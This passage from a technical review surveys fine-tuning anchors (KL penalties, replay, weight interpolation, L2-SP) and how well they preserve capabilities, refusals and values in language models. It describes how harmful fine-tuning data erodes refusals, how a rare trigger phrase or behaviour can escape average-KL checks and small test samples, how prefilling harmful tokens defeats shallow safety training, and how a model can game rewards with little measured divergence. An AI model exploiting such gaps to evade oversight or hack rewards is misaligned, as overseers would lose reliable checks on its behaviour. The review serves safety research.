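| Gentle LoRA, no anchor | 53.9% | 61.0% | 85.0% |

Gentler training settings seem to have prevented forgetting, although Murtaza and colleagues credit the anchors. The anchored runs used a learning rate a quarter as high as the aggressive run's, a lower LoRA rank, and updates to the attention layers only. In their control experiment (last row), removing the anchor while keeping those settings gave the same result across three random seeds. The tie between the four anchors therefore doesn't show that they are equally good, because there was hardly any forgetting for them to prevent.

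The choice of trainable layers can also change which method ranks first. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, compared five methods, including EWC and Learning without Forgetting, on sequences of image tasks. They varied how much of the network they trained, from only the last block to all eight. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other.

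The average τ ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 across five datasets. Five methods form ten pairs, so an average of about 1 to 2.5 pairs swapped order when the trainable layers changed. The rankings differed most between training very few layers and training all of them. Iordache and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed, so some swaps may reflect a penalty strength that suited one depth better than another. Their networks also started from random weights, so the result is a reason for caution about comparisons in general but doesn't show how to rank anchors for pretrained models.

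### Why the results for KL conflict

Riemer et al. and Chavan et al. both applied reverse KL to Qwen models during supervised fine-tuning, with β between 0.001 and 0.1. One group found large benefits when comparing models that had learned the new task equally well, while the other found no benefit on finance. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

Model size is an unlikely cause. The penalty worked on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and failed on one with 8 billion. Size also has no consistent effect on forgetting. Losses grew with size in the experiments by Riemer and colleagues, but in a two-epoch comparison by Chavan and colleagues, SFT lost 18.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 27.1 at 4 billion and 15.6 at 32 billion.

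The strength of the penalty doesn't explain the conflict well. The two groups' code may have applied the same β differently, but the penalty was strong enough to affect training on finance. At its strongest, it cut accuracy on the new task from 73.4% to 66.0%, without protecting existing capabilities. One safety study found that a KL penalty can prevent a model from learning a task at all.

The direction of the KL can't fully explain the results, since both groups used reverse KL, but it may have contributed. Reverse KL does little to restore behaviour that has already become rare, and the finance model had lost most of its older abilities. Kaplan and colleagues got good results with forward KL, but they changed too many other things to show whether the direction was responsible. A direct test would repeat the finance runs with forward KL.

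The choice of prompts is a more promising explanation, although the penalty, when used alone, covered only new-task text in both experiments. In the combined runs by Riemer and colleagues, the penalty may also have covered the web pages, because they were extra training examples. Kaplan and colleagues measured KL partly on questions the model already knew. In both cases, the anchored text resembled the abilities being tested. The finance solutions are not much like a programming test, and fine-tuning on them reduced the programming score from 92.1% to 24.4%, with or without the weakest penalty.

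The training text probably mattered most. Riemer and colleagues trained on short answers, with at most 512 tokens of context. Chavan and colleagues trained a reasoning model on long worked solutions from other sources, including science solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Their penalty uses the original model's prediction for each token of these solutions, which the original model might never have written, so it doesn't directly protect how the model reasons when it writes its own text. Earlier work on forgetting also found that training on answers to which a model assigns low probability does more damage, and the smaller losses on the older chat model fit this explanation.

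But the amount of training also differed. Riemer and colleagues trained small LoRA matrices on 1,000 examples per task, while Chavan and colleagues updated all the weights on larger sets of much longer text. Either the heavier training or the use of text the model didn't write could have kept the penalty from preserving old abilities. To separate these effects, researchers could fine-tune Qwen3-8B on finance solutions of equal length, written either by another model or by Qwen3-8B itself, and compute the KL penalty on either those solutions or general text. Running each combination at several learning rates would show whether a KL penalty fails on reasoning models in general or only when its prompts don't cover the old abilities.

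## Which methods keep safety training and values

An anchor that preserves a model's skill at mathematics or programming may not preserve its refusals, so researchers test safety separately. Methods that use some safety examples during fine-tuning have preserved refusals best. There is less evidence on broader values, and most of it concerns KL penalties.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

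Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared six methods on a model that they had safety-trained themselves. They taught the pretrained LLaMA2-7B to refuse 5,000 harmful requests and to answer 5,000 harmless ones that look similar. They then used LoRA to fine-tune it on school mathematics (GSM8K), the sentiment of film reviews, or Python programming. The methods were:

- EWC, with the Fisher information estimated for the safety task.
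- MagMax, a merging method. It compares how far each weight has moved from the pretrained model after safety training and after the new task, and keeps the larger change.
- Hidden-state matching, adapted from Learning without Forgetting. It penalises changes to the last hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its output scores, on the new task's own data.
- A-GEM, which removes the part of an update that would raise the loss on a small set of stored safety examples.
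- Stored-logit replay, which penalises changes to the output scores on such a set.
- Refresh Learning, which trains on the stored examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each update.

The ASR figures below are averages over three sets of harmful requests, with a safety classifier judging the answers.

| Method | Mathematics, ASR | Mathematics, accuracy | Reviews, ASR | Reviews, accuracy | Code, ASR | Code, problems solved |
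|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no protection | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Hidden-state matching | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Stored-logit replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
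| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

The three methods that store safety examples kept the attack success rate below 2% on every task. They lost two or three points in mathematics, which could be chance on a test of 500 problems. Refresh Learning's loss of eight points on film reviews is too large to be chance.

A model trained with EWC learned mathematics almost normally but lost many of its refusals. On code, it kept most refusals but solved fewer than half as many problems. Alssum and colleagues give only one result per task, so a different penalty strength might have worked better on either task. The Fisher information may also have underestimated the importance of the weights behind refusals, as it does for any behaviour that a model performs almost always.

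The MagMax result provides little evidence about ordinary interpolation. MagMax builds its merged model from the pretrained weights, which had no safety training, whereas interpolation moves the fine-tuned model back towards the safe one.

### Harmful examples in the training data

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't be sure that the customers' data is harmless. Alssum and colleagues therefore replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful requests and compliant answers. The table shows the resulting attack success rate (ASR).

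| Share of harmful data | SFT, no protection | Hidden-state matching | Stored-logit replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 4.8% |

Hidden-state matching failed when a fifth of the data was harmful. It computes its penalty only on the customer's data, so on a harmful example the training loss pushes the model toward compliance while the penalty pushes against it. More such examples can make the training loss outweigh the penalty. Stored-logit replay computes its penalty on separate safety prompts that the customer does not control.

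The collapse may have begun earlier than the table shows. In the paper's main tables, hidden-state matching has identical ASR with clean data and with 10% harmful data on all three tasks. This is unlikely to happen by chance, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

A-GEM also did worse when a tenth of the data was harmful, with its ASR on mathematics rising from 0.9% to 16.6%. Stored-logit replay needed few safety examples in that setting, reaching an ASR of 3.5% with 50 examples and 2.3% with 250. But it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 3.0% for hidden-state matching and 1.3% for unprotected fine-tuning.

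### Interpolating back towards the safe model

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested weight interpolation as a way to restore refusals without any safety data. They fine-tuned three chat models on four harmless tasks, averaged each result with the original model, and repeated everything with three random seeds. These are the ASRs for two of the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions:

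| New task | Llama-3-8B, SFT | Llama-3-8B, interpolated | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | Qwen2.5-7B, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4% | 6.4% | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 4.1% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Code | 11.7% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Tool use | 3.5% | 2.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 1.2% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. Interpolation recovered most of Llama's lost refusals and improved its score on every new task. It helped Qwen much less, partly because Qwen had lost little except on reasoning.

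Farn and colleagues chose the mixing weight by performance on the new task, so the chosen weight may not preserve safety. They also tried spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. Ordinary fine-tuning rotates the weights so little that the arc and the line should almost coincide. Yet Llama's attack success rate after medical training was 24.3% with the arc and 4.1% with the line. The selection procedure most likely picked different mixing weights for the two methods. A developer who uses interpolation for safety should therefore measure refusals at several mixing weights.

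The recovery suggests that fine-tuning doesn't erase refusals. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) draws the same conclusion from six models. The losses of the original and fine-tuned versions correlated at 0.77 to 0.995 on harmful requests, compared with at most 0.55 on ordinary text. However, the harmful text came from HEx-PHI, a set of instructions, so the correlation may mainly show that both versions predict the same requests poorly, not that both refuse them.

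Their repair method is stronger evidence. It raises the loss on harmful examples while using the curvature of the task loss to limit damage to the new skill. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut harmful responses to 3.0%, compared with 8.1% for the best other method they tried.

### Preserving old behaviour or teaching better behaviour

Replaying a safety example can mean training the model on a supplied refusal or keeping its output scores close to the original model's. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested the two separately. They fine-tuned two chat models on code, German summaries and science questions, one task after another, while replaying the same 500 examples throughout. In 350 examples, a harmful request was paired with a refusal, and in the other 150, a similar but harmless request was paired with a helpful answer.

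The table gives averages over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of difficult but harmless requests that the model refuses.

| Method | Mistral-7B, ASR | Mistral-7B, over-refusal | Llama-3-8B, ASR | Llama-3-8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stored logits only | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
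| Supplied answers only | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching stored logits kept each model close to how it originally behaved, including its faults. Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests, even though the researchers had selected replay prompts that it originally handled well. Llama still refused most of the difficult harmless requests, a behaviour that unprotected fine-tuning had largely removed. Training on supplied answers made Mistral much safer than it was originally, but it also refused two thirds of the harmless requests.

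An output anchor therefore suits a model whose behaviour the developer already likes. A developer who wants a safer model needs examples of the better behaviour, and has to check how training on them affects the model's responses to harmless requests. In two task orders on Mistral, a more even mixture of harmful and harmless examples reduced over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 1 to 6 points.

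None of this was visible in the scores on the new tasks. Mistral's average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under every method. The order of the tasks also affected safety. Learning science questions first raised Llama's ASR to only 10.4%, but models that learned them last ended with an average ASR of 47.7%. Repeating one task order with three random seeds gave the same overall pattern.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured the "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests. Stored-logit matching left Mistral's direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original, while training on supplied answers reduced the similarity to 0.718. Yet the model trained on supplied answers was the one with the 1.0% ASR. Checking whether the refusal direction is preserved is therefore a poor substitute for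 testing refusals.

### Restricting the direction of weight changes

L2-SP treats all directions in weight space alike, but some may be much worse for safety than others. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked models during fine-tuning on harmless data and found that as they refused less, their weights drifted further towards "danger directions", while movement along the safety directions stayed the same. Even a small total move from the original weights could therefore harm safety if most of it is in a dangerous direction.

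Several methods try to identify a safe direction in advance. As *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains, SafeLoRA takes the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of the same model without that training. If a LoRA update deviates too much from the space this difference defines, SafeLoRA projects it onto that space. AsFT applies a similar restriction at each training step.

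SafeLoRA's results vary. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it after training, with one threshold for both models. It lowered Llama's ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, the ASR was slightly higher with SafeLoRA than without it. In one task order, a stricter threshold cut Mistral's ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%, about the original model's level. They didn't measure performance on the new tasks, so it's unknown whether these settings reduced it.

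Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that restricting weights alone can't work. For a layer with weights *W* and input *h*, the change in the output, before the activation function, is approximately

$$\Delta y\approx W_0\,\Delta h+\Delta W\,h_0 .$$

A constraint on the weights limits the second term but not the first, because the layer's input may still change. A constraint on activations for known prompts limits Δ*h* on those prompts, but Δ*W* may still cause problems on others.

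For a fixed prompt, a layer's input can change only if the weights of earlier layers change, so a penalty on every weight, such as L2-SP, limits changes to both the layer's weights and its input. This weakens the objection to constraining weights, but the objection still applies to methods that constrain only some layers or directions, including the weight constraint that Peng and colleagues use.

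CWAC combines two constraints. It removes the part of each weight update that would respond to the internal signals of known harmful prompts. It also penalises changes in features linked to refusal, which a separate network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the model's internal states.

CWAC was tested on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned on film reviews, news classification and mathematics. With plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the average share of unsafe answers ranged from 42% to 66%. With CWAC it was about 10% for three of the models and 24% for Mistral, with almost no loss of accuracy on the new tasks. Either of CWAC's two constraints alone beat most of the competing methods, and using both worked best. When half of the film-review data was harmful, 30.8% of answers were unsafe with CWAC, compared with 82.0% with SFT.

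Differences between papers make it unsafe to rank CWAC against stored-logit replay from their published scores. After plain fine-tuning on GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved 24.8% of the problems in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues and 70.8% in those by Peng and colleagues. The two sets of experiments used different starting models and training settings.

### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

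Preventing broadly harmful behaviour is a different problem from preserving refusals. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) studied the first problem in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in one subject, then asked it open questions on other topics and had GPT-4o-mini judge the replies. They also tested whether the model had learned the harmful answers in the training subject, because a method that blocks that learning could also block useful learning.

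The KL penalty used the training data itself as anchor prompts. The feature-distance penalty, LDIFS, discouraged changes in the model's internal states at every fifth layer. Replay added 5% harmless examples from a general instruction dataset. These were chosen either at random or by a rule that excluded refusals and favoured answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the aligned model did.

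| Method | Legal data, misaligned elsewhere | Legal data, misaligned in subject | Medical data, misaligned elsewhere | Medical data, misaligned in subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.3% | 22.7% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 2.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 26.8% | 22.0% | 20.2% | 51.3% |
| Random harmless examples | 2.3% | 21.2% | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| Selected harmless examples | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.5% | 52.4% |

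The KL penalty removed about nine tenths of the general misalignment, but it also reduced what the model learned from the training data. The selected harmless examples reduced misalignment outside the training subject at least as much and hardly affected learning within it, but the KL-trained models gave far fewer incoherent answers. After legal training, 2.3% of the KL model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 15.0% for selected examples and 22.7% without protection.

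Most of these scores come from single runs. Two runs of the KL penalty on legal data at the same setting gave 2.2% and 3.0%, so small differences between the best methods may be due to chance. The evidence for KL's large effect is stronger because it appeared in all four subjects and again in a model with 32 billion parameters, where the penalty reduced misalignment after legal training from 40.8% to 5.8%.

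On legal data, weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.03 was a poor compromise, because the model learned most of the training behaviour but gave misaligned answers on other subjects 18.4% of the time. On medical data, the same setting halved general misalignment without reducing learning in the subject.

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the penalty blocks harmless learning. In one task, arithmetic symbols swapped meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. The model solved 30% to 38% of these problems after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0% or 1% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, it scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

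The difference probably depends on what the reference model already predicts. It strongly predicts answers that treat a plus sign as addition, and the new answers contradict those predictions. Answering a Faroese question mostly requires finding the right words in a passage, and the reference model doesn't strongly predict a wrong answer.

Even so, it is surprising that the model learned nothing at a penalty strength of 0.1. With forward KL on the training prompts, the weighted-average formula would still give the new answer a probability of at least 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The program may have applied the penalty more strongly than the coefficient suggests, for example by summing it over tokens while averaging the training loss. The result shows that a KL penalty can block learning, but not that a strength of 0.1 will generally do so.

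In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy fell gradually as the penalty grew stronger. It was 90.7% without the penalty, 87.7% at a strength of 0.1 and 61.3% at 1.0, which is below the untrained model's 66.3%. These figures are averages over three seeds.

### Why matching internal features worked once and failed once

Alssum and colleagues cut the attack success rate from 66.0% to 2.7% by matching hidden states, while the feature-distance penalty used by Kaczér and colleagues had almost no effect. The best explanation is that the penalties differed in strength. Hidden-state matching constrained learning enough to lower mathematics scores by 4.4 points on LLaMA2-7B and 13.2 points on Mistral-7B. Kaczér and colleagues varied the strength of their penalty by a factor of 100, and even what the model learned in the training subject barely changed. Their penalty was probably too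 weak to constrain anything, so the experiment doesn't show that a stronger one would fail.

Which layer is matched may also matter. Keeping the last hidden state fixed is nearly the same as anchoring the outputs, but matching only earlier layers lets later layers change the output.

The training data differed too. Hidden-state matching worked on harmless data but failed when 20% of it was harmful, whereas every answer in the emergent misalignment datasets was harmful. A fair test would run both penalties on the same data, at strengths high enough to noticeably reduce learning.

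### Using alignment examples as anchor prompts

A developer can also compute the KL penalty on examples of good behaviour instead of on the new task's data. Researchers tried this while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Adding these examples to the training data prevented general misalignment only when they were weighted heavily enough to reduce learning of the new task. A reverse KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off. It also beat a penalty on changes to the hidden layers and a method that removed conflicting parts of each update.

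The comparison somewhat favours KL because the example answers came from sources other than Qwen3-8B. Training on them teaches their style and any flaws, and some were not especially well aligned. The KL penalty instead uses the reference model's own predictions on the same text. Ordinary training might do better on answers written by the reference model. Kaczér and colleagues tried something similar by regenerating their random harmless examples with the original model. This reduced misalignment further on legal and security data but not on medical data or code.

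The protection depends on which topics the alignment examples cover. In a second experiment, researchers trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Whenever a user in the training data proposed an answer, it was correct, so the model always agreed. It became better at mathematics but also began to confirm false claims, including claims about medicine and capital cities. Examples of correcting a user about capital cities did not stop it from confirming wrong divisors, but examples about divisors did. The results varied considerably between runs, but they suggest that alignment examples have to cover the kinds of situation in which the developer wants good behaviour.

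### Changes in persona

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler changes after training on harmless data. They compared six training objectives, including plain SFT and SFT with a reverse KL penalty, on up to 800,000 tokens. They measured persona with tests of the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy).

Models generally endorsed these traits more as training continued. The increase was clear for plain SFT at 400,000 tokens and above. Models trained with the KL penalty showed no statistically significant change at any amount of training. This is encouraging, but they could still have changed by an amount the test didn't detect. They also gained less on the new tasks, so they may have kept their persona partly by learning less.

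The results for refusals are less favourable to KL. Five kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals) succeeded an average of 11.5% of the time against models trained on mathematics with the KL penalty, and 8.5% of the time with plain SFT. On engineering, law and cybersecurity, KL was slightly better, but by less than the margins of error. These averages fit poorly with the paper's statement that KL substantially limits the increase in vulnerability. The loss formula as printed also subtracts the KL term, which would reward a model for moving away from its reference, but this is probably a misprint.

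### What is missing for L2-SP and soups

None of these experiments tested L2-SP or a model soup. Farn and colleagues compared interpolation with weight decay and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but neither of these pulls the model towards its safe starting point. The method most similar to L2-SP in the safety comparisons is Lisa, which alternates between training on safety data and on the new task, and limits how far the weights move between switches. With 10% harmful data, Alssum and colleagues measured an ASR of 1.8% for Lisa on mathematics, but this may be mostly due to its safety examples. Earlier work on bias is discouraging. After a model's bias had been reduced, L2-SP generally preserved no more of that reduction than ordinary fine-tuning did.

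L2-SP might be poorly suited to preventing emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming misaligned in only one subject. If so, L2-SP's penalty on weight distance would favour general misalignment whenever both fit the training data equally well. A strong enough penalty could still prevent both.

A soup may also fail to preserve refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that unprotected fine-tuning raised the attack success rate in all six task orders on both of their main models. Because this happened so consistently, the weakening of refusals is probably part of the change that all runs share, and averaging keeps that change.

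### What refusal rates and judged answers leave out

A refusal rate measures only one narrow part of safety. Farn et al. and Peng et al. tested only openly harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Classifiers usually label each answer as either harmful or safe, so a vague sentence of bad advice can count the same as detailed instructions for a crime. A model can also achieve an attack success rate (ASR) of zero by refusing everything, so over-refusal needs a separate test.

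*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can stay within a limit on its average decline in safety and still become much less safe on a substantial share of prompts. For example, if the loss on a set of refusals rises by 0.1 nats on average, it could have risen by a full nat on a tenth of them and not at all on the rest.

Judging a model's answers reveals more about its values, but the samples are small. Kaczér and colleagues base their general misalignment scores on only eight questions, each asked in three formats. Personality tests record which statements a model endorses, but the model may act differently.

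These measurements don't show whether a model admits a mistake when doing so would make it look worse, or whether it respects a user's wishes when nobody is checking. None of the experiments had a model carry out a long task with tools, where it could do harm without receiving a harmful request. A model that is misaligned only in certain contexts could also pass all of these tests.

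## What a small distance does and does not guarantee

Anchoring appeals to developers partly because tests miss things. They hope that a fine-tuned model that stays very close to a trusted reference model can't have changed in some harmful way that nobody thought to test for. How far this is justified depends on the anchor, because each one limits a different quantity and leaves others unconstrained.

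### Rare prompts

A KL penalty limits an average over prompts. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's answers by 10 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and by nothing on the rest. The average is then 0.001 nats, the same as if every prompt had changed by 0.001 nats. On a yes-or-no question, 0.001 nats is a shift from 50% to about 52%. Ten nats of reverse KL is enough for the fine-tuned model to always give an answer that the reference model gave once in 22,000 attempts.

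The developer may not detect even the 0.001. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of the affected ones, in which case the measured KL is zero. A sample needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Checking the largest KL on any single prompt, as well as the average, helps only if the sample includes an affected prompt.

Rarity also weakens the penalty during training. If a trigger phrase appears in 1% of a customer's training examples but in 0.01% of the anchor prompts, the training loss gives it a hundred times as much weight as a forward KL penalty with β = 1. The weighted-average formula then gives the new response to that phrase a probability of at least 0.99.

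### Rare answers to a single prompt

The same thing can happen within one prompt. If the reference model gives an answer with probability *q*, fine-tuning raises this to α, and all other answers keep their relative proportions, then

$$\text{reverse KL}=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{q}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q},\qquad \text{forward KL}=q\ln\frac{q}{\alpha}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\alpha}.$$

Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a reverse KL of 0.08 nats and a forward KL of 0.01. The two values swap for the opposite change. Forward KL therefore penalises losing old behaviour more than gaining new behaviour. When the reference probability *q* is tiny, raising it to α gives a forward KL of almost exactly −ln(1 − α), regardless of *q*. If the reference model gave an answer once in a trillion attempts, raising its probability to one in a hundred still gives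 a forward KL of only 0.01 nats, while the reverse KL grows to 0.22.

These formulas also give a guarantee. Sorting all possible answers into two kinds, such as harmful and harmless, can never increase the KL divergence. The KL on a prompt therefore limits how common any kind of answer can become, including kinds that nobody tests. For a kind of answer with a probability of one in a million under the reference model, the limits are:

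| KL on the prompt (nats) | Highest possible probability, reverse KL | Highest possible probability, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 76% | 99.995% |

Whether 0.16% is low enough depends on the behaviour and on how many people use the model. If a million users each sent this prompt once, about 1,600 would get the bad answer, yet a tester who sampled 100 answers would have an 85% chance of never seeing it.

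### A few decisive tokens

One early choice can change a long answer completely. Suppose a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, and its first token determines whether it refuses. If fine-tuning changes only the first token's probabilities, so that the model complies half the time, the reverse KL for the whole answer is 2.8 nats. Averaged over 300 tokens, that is 0.009 nats per token, which looks negligible on a training chart.

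Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had mostly taught Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT how to begin a refusal. They compared each chat model with its pretrained version, token by token, on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two versions was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

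Two further tests support this reading. The pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", this fell to 2.1%. Starting the chat model's answer with five tokens of a harmful reply raised its attack success rate from near zero to 42.1%.

Fine-tuning can undo such safety training quickly. With 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the largest changes were again in the first tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a loss that restrains some tokens more than others. For the token at position *t*, with probability *p* under the current model and *p*₀ under the reference model, it is

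$$L_t=\frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\left[1+\left(\frac{p_0}{p}\right)^{\beta_t}\right].$$

Its gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by 2/(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β_t). When a token is ten times as likely as under the reference model, this factor is 0.02 for β_t = 2 and 0.89 for β_t = 0.1. A high β_t therefore stops a token's probability from rising far, while a low one has little effect. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last row uses a β_t of 0.5 on the first token, 2 on the next four and 0.1 afterwards.

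| Constraint | ASR after training on harmful examples | Accuracy after training on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| β_t = 0.1 on every token | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| β_t = 0.5 on every token | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| β_t = 2 on every token | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Strong on the first five tokens only | 4.6% | 37.4% |

Of the three constraints applied evenly across tokens, the weakest hardly protected refusals, and the strongest severely reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics, which was 25.5% before any training. The middle one protected most refusals and still allowed some learning, but concentrating the constraint on the first five tokens protected more refusals and allowed more learning.

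Part of the protection came from raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, which the constrained runs also did. On harmless dialogue summaries, this warm-up alone cut the attack success rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, and adding the constraint lowered it only to 3.2%. On the harmful examples, warm-up alone did not help, and the attack success rate was 89.4%. The constraint therefore matters mainly when the data trains the model to comply with harmful requests.

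The protection a KL penalty gives also depends on the depth of the reference model's safety training. If a harmful answer has ten points at which the reference model would stop 90% of the time, that model has a one in ten billion chance of completing it. A fine-tuned model that always completes the answer must then have a reverse KL of at least 23 nats from the reference model. With only one such point, the minimum is 2.3 nats.

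Training can add such points. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on examples that begin with a harmful reply and then switch to a refusal. After this training, attacks that started the model's answer with five harmful tokens succeeded only 2.8% of the time, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still raised the attack success rate to 55.2%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between tokens 20 and 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of harmfulness grow clearer further into a harmful answer. Researchers can easily read these signs only after inserting the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, so a model may represent the harm internally and still keep writing.

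### High reward for almost no KL

In reinforcement learning, the reward for a rare answer can outweigh the increase in KL from making that answer more likely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when a model can earn a high reward this way without becoming more useful. They write the reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an answer and *X* is the error in the reward.

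Their result depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *t* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some model meets both. To construct one, raise the total probability of all answers with rewards above *t* to *c*/*t*. Since each of them earns at least *t*, the average reward rises by roughly *c* or more. The reverse KL is approximately

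$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

Suppose the reference model's chance of giving an answer with reward above *t* is 1/*t*³, and *c*, the desired gain in average reward, is 10. With *t* = 1,000, the fine-tuned model gives answers above *t* 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.15 nats. With *t* = 1,000,000, it gives them once in 100,000 attempts and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats, but the average reward still rises by at least 10. If the chance were *e*^(−*t*) instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats however large *t* was.

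Kwa and colleagues also prove that if *V* is light-tailed, a model with a KL near zero has almost the same average *V* as the reference model. Heavy-tailed errors therefore allow a very large reward with no real improvement. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But if *V* and *X* are independent and light-tailed, and *V* has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value of the optimal model without limit.

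The theorem applies only when rewards can be enormous, so it doesn't cover much of today's training on mathematics and code, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Reward models could in principle meet the condition, but the two that Kwa and colleagues examined mostly appeared light-tailed. When they searched for text that one of the models scored too highly, the best they found was only 1.9 points above normal, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats. Rewards based on real-world outcomes are a more likely source of trouble, since some, such as trading profits, are heavy-tailed.

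The theorem also shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier version on the forum LessWrong, suggested that it could be impossible to tell such a model from the reference model by watching its actions. A reader pointed out that training would normally have to sample the extreme answers, and that their rewards would stand out as outliers. The writers changed "impossible" to "difficult", but remained concerned about future systems that work out how to get an extreme reward without trying it in training.

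The post also suggests capping how much any answer's probability can grow. With a cap of 100 times, an answer with a probability of one in a million could never exceed one in 10,000, whatever its reward. This addresses the problem directly, but it would also limit good answers that the reference model rarely produces.

Light tails don't make a KL penalty sufficient either. Gao and colleagues found earlier that true quality eventually fell as optimisation continued, even though the reward models tested here looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and value aren't independent, since the answers a reward model overrates most may also be bad.

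### Anchoring to an imitation

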